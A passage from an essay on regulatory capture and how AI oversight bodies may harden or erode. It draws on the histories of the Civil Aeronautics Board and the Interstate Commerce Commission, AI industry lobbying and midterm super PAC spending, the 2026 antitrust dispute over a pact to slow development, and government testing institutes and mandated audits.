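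The evidence is mixed on whether regulators go easy on defendants to improve their chances of a private-sector job. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission through 284 civil cases over misleading accounts from 1990 to 2007. Lawyers who later joined private law firms were generally tougher, presumably because winning hard cases showed employers how good they were, although there was some evidence of softer enforcement in Washington, D.C.

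Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that patent examiners, by contrast, granted roughly 13 to 18% more patents to the firms that later hired them. Other inventors cited the extra patents less often, which suggests that the examiners had been lenient rather than that those firms had better inventions.

The two results are compatible if staff try to demonstrate the skill that their next employer wants. A trial lawyer can demonstrate skill by winning cases, while an examiner who rejects a weak application has much less to show. Testers of AI models may be closer to the lawyers, because finding a dangerous flaw that others missed would help them build a reputation. Staff who approve paperwork from a handful of possible employers would be closer to the examiners.

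### What would count as proof of capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that a suspicious pattern, such as a lenient decision followed by a job, makes capture plausible but doesn't prove it. People often infer capture from such evidence anyway. A favourite example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, predicting that it would come to take "the business and railroad view of things" as it got older. The letter only shows what one interested observer expected, though scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence of capture.

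Carpenter and Moss reserve the word "capture" for cases in which the industry itself deliberately and repeatedly steers the regulation. Someone who claims that this has happened should

- give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong,
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and
- show that the industry sought the change, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

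Showing that firms benefited from a rule isn't enough to prove capture, because almost any rule makes some firms better off than others. A rule's survival is also weak evidence. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to the federal limit on cotton dust once they had paid to comply with it, and he inferred that they liked the barrier it posed to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule might also have survived through inertia, because the American system makes any law hard to change, or because the public supported it.

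Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would do better if the government scrapped the rule or replaced the agency. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is fairly common, and they criticise the habit of treating any sign of capture as an argument for deregulation. Capture can also be "corrosive", meaning that firms use their influence to weaken the rules that bind them rather than to keep out competitors. In AI, corrosive capture would be a form of erosion, and abolishing the agency would complete the weakening of the rules that the industry had begun.

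New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls Carpenter and Moss's definition exceptionally demanding, because people disagree about the public interest, and notes that probably no case meets it without controversy. Carpenter and Moss accept that they may miss some real capture, but consider this a smaller problem than the many loose accusations. For a legislature, the right standard of proof depends on the remedy. It should want strong proof before abolishing a safety regulator, but plausible suspicion is enough to justify publishing the regulator's meetings with industry.

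### The Civil Aeronautics Board

Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board is the case that comes closest to their standard. Congress created it in 1938, when airlines were small and losing money, and legislators worried that unrestrained competition would ruin the industry. Airlines needed the board's permission to fly a route between states or to change a fare. The sixteen existing trunk airlines, which flew the main long-distance routes, received rights to the routes they already served.

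No new trunk airline joined the original sixteen for four decades. A Senate investigation in the 1970s found that the board received 79 applications from would-be entrants between 1950 and 1974 and approved none. Mergers had meanwhile reduced the sixteen to ten.

Airlines that flew only within one state were outside the board's authority and charged lower fares. In 1974 a passenger could fly the 338 miles from Los Angeles to San Francisco for $18.75, while the 399-mile flight from Boston to Washington, which the board regulated, cost $41.67. Differences in weather and traffic explained only part of the gap. Yet the protected airlines didn't get especially rich. They couldn't compete on price, so they added flights and served better meals, and about half their seats flew empty. Unions also won good wages. By the time reformers attacked the system, these costs had used up much of the extra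 profit that protection made possible.

Most airlines still defended airline regulation, as did their unions and many small towns that feared losing their flights. Senator Edward Kennedy began to break up this coalition in 1975 with hearings organised by the law professor Stephen Breyer. Carpenter and Moss quote Donald Baker of the Justice Department, who testified that regulatory agencies had generally used their broad discretion to favour the firms they regulated. The hearings turned an obscure subject into a story about high fares at a time of high inflation. Consumer advocates and business groups that agreed on little else supported reform.

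President Ford supported deregulation, and in 1977 President Carter made Alfred Kahn, an economist who wanted more competition, chairman of the board. Kahn and his colleagues approved discount fares and opened routes without waiting for a new law, so the airlines could no longer preserve the old system by blocking a bill in Congress. United, the largest airline, had already come out for deregulation while others opposed it. The board had been giving new routes to United's smaller rivals, and United expected to grow faster without the board's control.

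The Airline Deregulation Act of October 1978 abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board in stages. The board's authority over routes ended in December 1981 and its authority over domestic fares in January 1983, and it closed on the first day of 1985. It closed on schedule partly because hardly anyone still depended on it by then. Small towns did better at protecting their interests. The Act gave them subsidised flights for ten years, and Congress later extended the programme and then made it permanent.

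This case meets part of Carpenter and Moss's standard. The fares within California and Texas supply a testable account of the public interest, and the board's record on applications shows whom it favoured. But Carpenter and Moss find that proof of the remaining element, effective action by the airlines to cause the shift, is still elusive. The board may have kept newcomers out because officials sincerely believed in the mission that Congress gave them during the Depression. If so, the agency may not have been captured when it made its decisions, but the rule was still entrenched, because the reason for it had lapsed and those who gained from it helped to block change.

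### The Interstate Commerce Commission

The Interstate Commerce Commission lasted much longer. Congress created it in 1887 after years of complaints from farmers and merchants that railroads overcharged on routes without competition and gave secret discounts to big customers. But business also had reasons to want some control. American Heritage's *The Regulatory Agencies* recounts that businessmen were the first to limit competition by controlling prices and output themselves. Railroads had formed pools to keep rates up, but these kept collapsing because members cheated.

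In its early years, the Interstate Commerce Commission's main problem was losing power. The Supreme Court ruled in 1897 that it could not set rates, and for several years it could do little more than collect information and complain. Congress gave it power over maximum rates in 1906, after President Theodore Roosevelt had taken up the cause. An observer in 1900 could easily have concluded that the railroads had permanently defeated regulation.

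Congress then changed the commission's purpose. In 1920 it told the commission to look after the railroads' financial health, and let it set minimum rates and control the building and closing of lines. In 1935 Congress extended the commission's authority to trucking, which had been taking business from the railroads. Existing trucking firms received certificates, but a newcomer had to persuade the commission that the public needed its service. Stigler observed that the number of licensed carriers fell steadily while the freight they hauled grew enormously, even though applications for new certificates exceeded 5,000 a year. The certificates were valuable, and firms bought and sold them. In 1948 Congress overrode President Truman's veto of a law that let carriers set rates together without facing antitrust suits.

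In 1952 the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that the commission had come to depend on the railroads for political support and should be abolished. Yet the railroads benefited less and less from the arrangement. The commission forced them to keep unprofitable lines open and was extremely slow. When the failing Rock Island railroad asked in 1964 to merge with a stronger one, the commission took about ten years to approve the merger, with conditions, and the Rock Island went bankrupt in 1975. By then, bankrupt companies owned more than a fifth of the country's track. A commission that simply served the railroads would have treated them better, so rigidity explains this behavior better than capture does.

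In trucking the rents were still large. Nancy Rose estimated in 1987 that unionised workers had received at least two-thirds of them, which explains why the Teamsters union fought for regulation alongside the trucking companies. The attack on regulation again came partly from inside the commission, which started approving nearly all applications in the late 1970s, and Carter appointed reformers who went further. Kennedy and Carter led the campaign in Congress, with support from the companies that paid to ship goods. The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 opened trucking to new firms, and the Staggers Rail Act, which most railroads welcomed, let them set most of their rates.

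The commission survived for another fifteen years with fewer duties and a much smaller staff. A Republican Congress looking for agencies to cut abolished it at the end of 1995 and gave its remaining work to a new Surface Transportation Board. Congress had opened the protected markets long before it abolished the commission, so an agency's survival is a poor guide to whether the rents it created have survived.

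Economists disagree about why these coalitions lost. One explanation is that the rents had shrunk until they were no longer worth defending. That fits the railroads and largely fits the airlines, but not trucking, as Peltzman conceded in 1989. Mahoney, in *Evolution of the Regulatory Contract*, points to changes in Congress. Until 1970, committee chairs had so much power that an industry with a few friendly chairs could stop almost any bill. Reforms in the 1970s, made for reasons unrelated to airlines or trucks, reduced the chairs' power and made deregulation easier to pass. Determined politicians and sympathetic commissioners also mattered for both airlines and trucking. This fortunate combination took about forty years to arrive for airlines and forty-five for trucks.

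### Do agencies ever die?

These two abolitions would mean little if they were freak events, as many people assume. Herbert Kaufman tested that assumption in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) by checking which of 175 federal organisations that existed in 1923 were still there in 1973. He found that 148 (85%) had survived. Their death rate was about 28 per 10,000 a year, roughly half the failure rate of private businesses over the period.

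But Kaufman compared only two dates, so his sample missed any agency created and closed between them, such as one that Congress created in 1933 and closed in 1943. The Depression and the Second World War produced many such short-lived agencies. David Lewis avoided this problem in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) by following 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 from their founding. By the end of the period, 62% were gone. Lewis also found that agencies were more likely to be terminated when their creators' political opponents came to power.

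The two studies differ in what they count and when they count it. Kaufman treated an organisation as alive if it continued under a new name or with new tasks. By his method, the American AI Safety Institute has been one continuous organisation, although it has changed its name twice and lost and gained duties. Neither study's death rate measures entrenchment directly, since some long-lived agencies are still useful.

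*Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), by Daniel Carpenter and Lewis, examines when agencies are most at risk of termination, using American agencies from the same half-century. It argues that politicians learn about an agency mostly from its occasional failures, so they need time to judge it. The data fit this argument. The risk of termination was low at first, rose over an agency's early years and then declined, and it was higher when the federal budget was under strain. An agency that survives the dangerous years is likely to last, whether or not it deserves to. Most AI oversight bodies are still in the early period when the risk is rising.

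International organisations also disappear more often than their reputation suggests. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of International Organizations* (2020) found that 39% of 561 intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815 had ceased to exist by 2015. Julia Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) found that about 52% of the international economic organisations it studied were working towards their goals, 10% were dead, and 38% were "zombies", which still held meetings and employed staff but made little progress on their mandates. Organisations were more likely to stay effective if their staff had real autonomy and if their headquarters was in a city where skilled people wanted to live.

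## Who is organising around AI oversight

AI companies, investors and donors had hired lobbyists and set up campaign committees before most AI rules took effect, whereas airlines and trucking companies built their alliances with regulators over decades.

### The groups and their stakes

Frontier developers have the most money at stake. Tests, audits and incident reports cost money and can delay a release. But a licensing regime would help them by keeping some rivals out, and a single federal law would replace a growing set of state laws. The companies disagree about how strict the rules should be. Anthropic campaigns for stronger safeguards, while OpenAI's president helps fund a campaign for lighter ones.

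Chipmakers such as Nvidia sell to most of the developers, so they gain from almost anything that makes the industry grow. Export licences hurt chipmakers most, because they lose sales in China. The US government also has a stake in those sales, since it takes a share of the revenue from some of them.

The current state laws spare most start-ups, but licensing could shut them out. Open-weight developers publish a model's trained parameters for anyone to download. They can't withdraw the model once other people have copied it, so they might also be unable to meet a duty to monitor its use or shut it down. Olson noted that would-be entrants seldom organise well, but venture capital partly solves this problem. A firm such as Andreessen Horowitz owns shares in many start-ups, so it may gain enough from a campaign to pay for it alone.

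Safety charities gain influence and jobs from oversight, and if they are right about the danger, they also get a safer world. Much of their money comes from a few rich donors. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz and another major donor, Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021.

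Security agencies and state officials also have interests to protect. Security agencies gain early access to models that can find flaws in software, which they can use for both defence and attack. These agencies don't file lobbying reports, so figures for lobbying and campaign spending don't measure their influence. State officials gain staff, fees and court cases, which they would lose if federal law overrode state AI laws. In May 2025, forty state attorneys general urged Congress to drop its proposed moratorium on those laws.

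### Lobbying and the 2026 midterms

AI companies are rapidly increasing their spending on federal lobbying from a low base. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million from July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarises a Financial Times report.

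Older technology companies still spend more. Google spent about $6.5 million in the same six months and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly as much as in previous years. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone. These companies also lobby on subjects such as privacy and children's safety, so only part of this spending is on AI.

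Far more money went into elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI developers and a few executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the midterms. Much of it went to super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats.

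Most of this money came from two opposing networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, also gave heavily. Public First wants stronger safeguards, and Anthropic is a major backer. Each network has one arm for each party. Smaller committees also took part, including the conservative Alliance for a Better Future and the Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger regulation.

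The table combines Stan's figures with those in White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | AI-related spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1 to $4.8 million, depending on the count, for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
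| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost in November |
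| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in the primary | Ricketts won |

Bores, a state legislator, co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, and his race was by far the most expensive. It accounted for about two-fifths of what the two networks spent on primaries, according to figures from The Intercept that Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reproduces. Bores lost even though his side spent more, but Leading the Future gained little because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

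The November results don't show that AI money puts voters off. Democrats won control of Congress, and most of the losing candidates in the table were Republicans who might have lost anyway. The industry's unpopularity probably still did some damage. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and on the same day voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the committees had already changed tactics in response to a backlash from both parties.

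A super PAC can also buy influence without changing an election's result. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes cryptocurrency committees doing the same to reward loyal politicians and inflate their own win rates. A senator who was always going to win may still remember who helped and fear what the same committee could spend on an opponent next time. That fear is probably weaker after November. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

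### The race between learning and political power

One defeat at the polls doesn't settle who will have more influence when lawmakers come to revise the rules. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, argues that time favours the industry. His argument has four steps:

1. Officials can learn only a little about a new technology's harms in a laboratory. They learn most of it once people use the technology widely, so their knowledge grows with the industry.
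2. As the industry grows, it also gains political power.
3. It uses that power to block rules that it dislikes.
4. By the time officials know which rules they need, they may no longer be able to pass them.

An example shows why slower growth alone wouldn't help. Suppose the industry starts at size 1 and doubles every year. Officials understand the harms when it reaches size 16, after four years, but the industry can block new rules from size 10, which it reaches after three years and four months. The officials are eight months too late. If the industry doubled only every two years, they would be sixteen months too late, because both their understanding and the industry's power to block rules depend on its size. They would do better if they could learn about the harms from something other than the industry's growth, such as laboratory tests, or if the industry had to be larger before it could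 block rules. If it had to reach size 20, officials would have about four months to act with yearly doubling.

An industry's political power depends on more than the size of its market. Callander lists four factors: how many votes the industry and its suppliers can deliver, how sympathetic the public is, how much money the industry has, and whether its voters live where the electoral system makes them count. He also expects the earliest companies to use their power against competitors by lobbying for standards that suit their own technology. Later companies would then have to copy that technology to avoid a political fight, and better approaches might go untried.

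Callander proposes two remedies. One is to make it harder for market power to become political power, for example by giving an independent agency authority over AI early. To overrule the agency, an industry would need a new law, which usually takes 60 of the 100 votes in the US Senate. He thinks a new agency dedicated to AI would be less prone to capture, but Congress could instead give the job clearly to an existing agency. Companies and activists could then no longer choose the friendliest regulator.

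His other remedy is to structure the industry so that no part of it has every ingredient of political power. For instance, a government might separate the companies with the most money from those with many workers and a sympathetic public image. Companies that compete in politics as well as in the market might also tell lawmakers more, since each would have reason to reveal what its rivals left out. Greater disclosure is less certain, though, and Callander cites his earlier work with Li, which found that market competition makes it harder for officials to get companies to reveal what they know about potential harms.

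The first remedy also risks entrenchment, because the 60-vote hurdle that protects a good rule from the industry would also protect an obsolete rule from reformers.

Political power may not grow as steadily as Callander assumes, either. He cites the cryptocurrency industry, the largest political contributor in the 2024 elections, as an alarming example. But in 2026, according to White, about half of the $154.5 million that the industry's main network spent went to losing candidates. The AI industry also has plenty of money but little public sympathy, and its biggest donors disagree with each other. Lawmakers therefore still have time to act, though perhaps not much.

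### How companies influence policy

Companies also influence policy in ways that spending reports don't record. Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), speaking in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts in government, universities and think tanks. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They asked what capture would look like and which channels of influence companies were using.

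Setting the agenda came up most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews. If a company gets lawmakers to discuss one danger, it may never have to argue about another. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and control over the information that officials receive in 9. Influence through the media and officials' deference to the industry's high status each came up in 7.

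Most of the experts interviewed worried that capture would produce weak rules or none, rather than strict rules that shut out newcomers. One described companies' attempts to weaken the EU AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising its compute threshold. This would be corrosive capture in Carpenter and Moss's terms. Yet most interviewees didn't think companies had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against premature accusations of capture.

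The study helps identify channels, but it can't show how well any of them work. Its sample is small, the researchers chose interviewees partly for convenience, and the interviews predate all three state laws. Most of its proposed remedies are meant to reduce officials' dependence on companies, through more technical staff in government, independent funding for researchers and better access for civil society.

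The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued in 2025 that AI safety rules are especially prone to capture. The free-market think tank R Street describes research that suggests two reasons. Companies know far more than officials about how their models work, so officials need their help to write the rules. Public alarm also pushes lawmakers to act before they understand AI well, and companies can supply the details. Similar conditions hold for medicines and nuclear power, so they are a reason to design AI rules carefully, not to avoid having them.

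### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle developed the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory of how sincere campaigners can help companies profit from regulation. It is named after two groups that supported American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers because they could sell illegal liquor without competition that day. The two groups didn't have to meet or like each other. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and the bootleggers had the money to help keep them in place. Yandle thinks regulation is especially durable when it has both kinds of supporter.

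Yandle applied the theory to AI in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. Altman had told the Senate in May 2023 that an agency should license AI systems and be able to withdraw a licence. Microsoft and Google also called for regulation. Yandle accepts that Altman's concern may be sincere, but points out that licensing could give OpenAI a lasting advantage if the company helped write the standards everyone else had to meet.

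R Street extends the argument, treating safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. Competition is intense. Leadership at the frontier has passed between five or six companies, and prices for a given quality of model have fallen by about 80% since 2023. A large company might therefore welcome a costly rule if it hurt smaller rivals more. A $10 million compliance bill is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales, but 20% for one with $50 million. Entrepreneurs who haven't yet founded their companies can't lobby against such a rule.

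The theory fits the licensing proposals of 2023 better than it fits the laws states have since passed, which do little to raise costs for small rivals. Companies may also want regulation because it makes the rules predictable, even if it gives them no advantage over rivals. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, reports that some AI executives who had backed President Trump's deregulation came to see his ad hoc crackdown on AI as worse than anything Biden had proposed.

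R Street would rather leave AI governance to private bodies, such as insurers and voluntary standard-setters, which would lose customers if they did a poor job. It offers credit-rating agencies as a model. But private governance can also be swayed by companies that profit from it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed, and the banks that issued the securities had paid for the ratings.

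### The dispute over antitrust relief

In September 2026, developers asked for measures that would clearly benefit them and perhaps the public. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. It proposed that every frontier developer let outside evaluators work inside the company, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek a global agreement.

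The second of these proposals runs into antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. On September 12, the day Amodei published his proposals, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with them. Six days later, four people who paid for chatbot subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google.

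Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs object to an agreement between the companies to slow down, which they say would make their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to each company slowing down on its own. Their lawyer also warned that AI "could kill us all" if private deals between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety.

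Congress had already been considering a smaller antitrust exemption. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a July bill by Senators Banks (Republican) and Schiff (Democrat) that would let AI companies share information about threats. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an attempt to attach an exemption to that year's defence bill. Companies can warn each other about a cyberattack without competing any less, but agreeing on how fast to improve their products directly restricts competition.

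Critics on the left also objected to requests for a dedicated AI regulator and for preemption of state laws. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout argued that these and the antitrust request would all free AI companies from ordinary law. In her view, liability already deters dangerous products, because investors avoid companies that might have to pay huge damages. She also thinks companies can control a new regulator more easily than an old one. She would rather have many enforcers, including state attorneys general and private citizens who can sue, so that companies could not escape enforcement by capturing one federal agency.

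Teachout and Callander disagree about a dedicated regulator, and the history of older agencies partly supports each. The Civil Aeronautics Board's protection of the airlines supports Teachout's view, but Congress had created that board to prevent ruinous competition. A dedicated AI agency with a narrow safety mandate and no power to limit the number of companies would have less to offer an industry that wanted protection. Teachout's reliance on liability is also weak in that lawsuits come after the harm, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

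Other critics focused on Anthropic's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei wanted a slowdown when his company was ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf doesn't claim that Amodei is insincere, but thinks that nobody should rely on the industry to restrain itself. Amodei had compared his evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse".

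Republican officials were just as suspicious. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. "Moat" is business slang for a barrier that protects a company from competitors.

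The developers argue that none of them can safely slow down alone. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure" against doing so. A company that paused to study its models would lose customers to one that didn't, and the less careful company would then lead the field. Amodei also argues that a slowdown would be more useful now than in 2023, because researchers could learn little about deception or loss of control from the models available then, while today's models show many of the faults they need to understand. If he is right, officials and researchers could learn without waiting for the industry to grow, which would improve their position in Callander's race.

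*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes putting much of this into law. The law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and a controlled pace of progress. This partly answers Karpf, since a law can carry penalties.

A pact to slow down AI development would save the companies money even if it made nobody safer. Suppose four companies each spend an extra $10 billion a year just to keep up with one another. The pact would save them a combined $40 billion a year. Customers would wait longer for better models, and the companies would have a strong reason to defend the pact after the danger had passed. After Congress let railroads and trucking firms set rates together in 1948, it took more than thirty years to open their markets to competition.

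An antitrust exemption would also weaken one of the few checks on the industry's political power, the disagreement among its companies. If they negotiated a common pace of development, they might start to negotiate common positions on other rules. Congress should therefore begin with the narrow exemption for threat information and let a public body, rather than the companies, decide any limit on pace. The companies may not need a broad exemption for much of their safety work. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* presents a lawyer's argument that existing law already gives them several ways to do this work together, with varying protection and oversight.

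### Is the safety movement an interest group?

The AI safety movement is plainly an interest group in the ordinary sense. It has paid staff, rich donors and access to officials, and Public First spent more on Bores's race than Leading the Future did. People who have built careers on reducing AI risk would find it hard to admit that the risk had become small. Some of the movement's donors have invested in Anthropic, and Anthropic itself pays for campaigns. Amodei (2026) counts his company among the "safety advocates" in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

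It is harder to say whether the movement is a distributional coalition in Olson's sense, because such a group works to enlarge its members' share of income. Amodei writes that safety advocates have mainly sought transparency laws, export controls on chips and data about AI's effects on jobs. Transparency laws and jobs data bring advocates little money. Export controls help American developers by holding back Chinese rivals, but they cost Nvidia sales, and many people support them for national security reasons.

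Advocates also often oppose the companies that are supposed to be their partners. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research charity, co-sponsored California's SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". He exaggerated, since Anthropic's money supports candidates who want more regulation, but he doesn't sound like an ally of the industry. Stigler's theory that an industry acquires the regulation it wants doesn't fit this case, because AI companies are funding opposing campaigns.

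The split doesn't rule out self-interest, because each side may be seeking rules that suit its own business. Anthropic sells itself as the careful company, so strict rules may cost it less than they cost a rival. In Yandle's theory, the Baptists sincerely support the law that makes the bootleggers rich. Similarly, Amodei could be right about the danger and honest about his reasons, and still benefit if Congress agreed with him.

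Lawmakers therefore can't judge a proposal by its supporters' motives. They can ask who would collect money from it, whether it would keep out newcomers, and whether its supporters would still want it if it hurt their funders. So far the safety charities do fairly well on these questions, because they earn little from the rules they support. That could change with the next round of laws. If Congress required outside evaluators at every frontier company, some nonprofits, as well as commercial audit firms, could come to depend on the requirement for income.

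## Testing institutes, evaluators and auditors

The government testing institutes are among the oldest AI safety institutions, so any hardening should appear in them early. So far, they seem to have eroded rather than hardened in the United States, and to have done neither in Britain. Private auditors could develop differently, because a law in Illinois and a bill in Congress would give them customers who are legally required to hire them.

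### The government institutes since 2023

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for directing industry, to make companies tell the government about training runs above a compute threshold set in the order. They also had to report how they protected the finished model and how it performed in safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting these reports every quarter, but it hadn't finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Three days later he told agencies to look for anything they had done under the order that hindered American leadership in AI, and to suspend or undo it.

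The American institute outlived the order because the Commerce Department had set it up separately, which also made it easy to remake. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes the present center as an entity that Secretary Lutnick created inside the department, with no statute establishing it. In his June 2025 announcement, Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He told the center to concentrate on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and the models of foreign rivals. The center kept testing models, and that September it published a critical evaluation of those from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. But it has never had much money, and in 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for it.

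The British institute grew out of a task force that received £100 million in 2023. By 2025 it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, making it by far the larger of the two. When Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed it that February, he said it would focus on security risks and crime, not bias or freedom of speech. It kept working on loss of control, though, and in July it launched a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Its legal position is weak because it is part of a government department, Parliament has given it no powers over companies, and a minister could close it.

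Hardly any of this looks like entrenchment yet. Ministers changed both institutes' names and remits at will, and the dangers they test for haven't passed. Their beneficiaries did organise once, in October 2024, when more than 60 companies and other organisations, including OpenAI, asked Congress to make the American institute permanent by the end of the year. Congress didn't, so the coalition failed to win a statute even for a $10 million office.

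Revoking the 2023 order was erosion, because it ended a reporting duty while the reason for that duty remained. The American institute is harder to classify. It lost part of its remit but later gained testing agreements and new tasks. Ending the reporting duty probably mattered more than renaming the institute, because it left federal testers dependent on what companies agree to show them.

### How an audit duty creates a trade

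A testing institute has to persuade legislators to fund it every year, but an auditor with a legal mandate doesn't, because the law requires its customers to be audited. Some private evaluators still depend largely on donations. METR, for example, doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, although it accepts free access and computing credits. Once a law requires audits, firms will hire specialists and build secure facilities to carry them out, and they will lose that investment if the law is repealed.

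Auditors would fight harder against cuts to required audits if the audits were more profitable. Suppose ten developers must each buy two audits a year at $5 million apiece, and five firms share the work equally. Each firm takes in $20 million a year. If the legislature halved the number of audits, each developer would save $5 million a year and each auditor would lose $10 million in revenue. In an open market with a 10% profit margin, that would cost each auditor only $1 million in profit. If licences kept rivals out and the margin were 50%, each auditor would lose $5 million in profit, as much as each developer would save.

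Even then, developers would together gain $50 million a year from removing the rule, while auditors would lose $25 million. Auditors could seldom save the rule alone if developers united against it, but some developers may side with them. OpenAI has endorsed the federal bill that would require outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A requirement that both auditors and their largest customers support would be hard to remove.

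### The Illinois audit

Each large developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, including its own safety framework, and whether its internal controls work. The audit doesn't assess the quality of the framework, so a company with a weak one could get a clean report by following it.

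The developer chooses and pays the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the two can't have any other financial tie and that the fee can't depend on the result. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* covers the same rules in the signed law. These rules stop a developer from paying a bonus for a clean report, but not from hiring a different auditor the next year.

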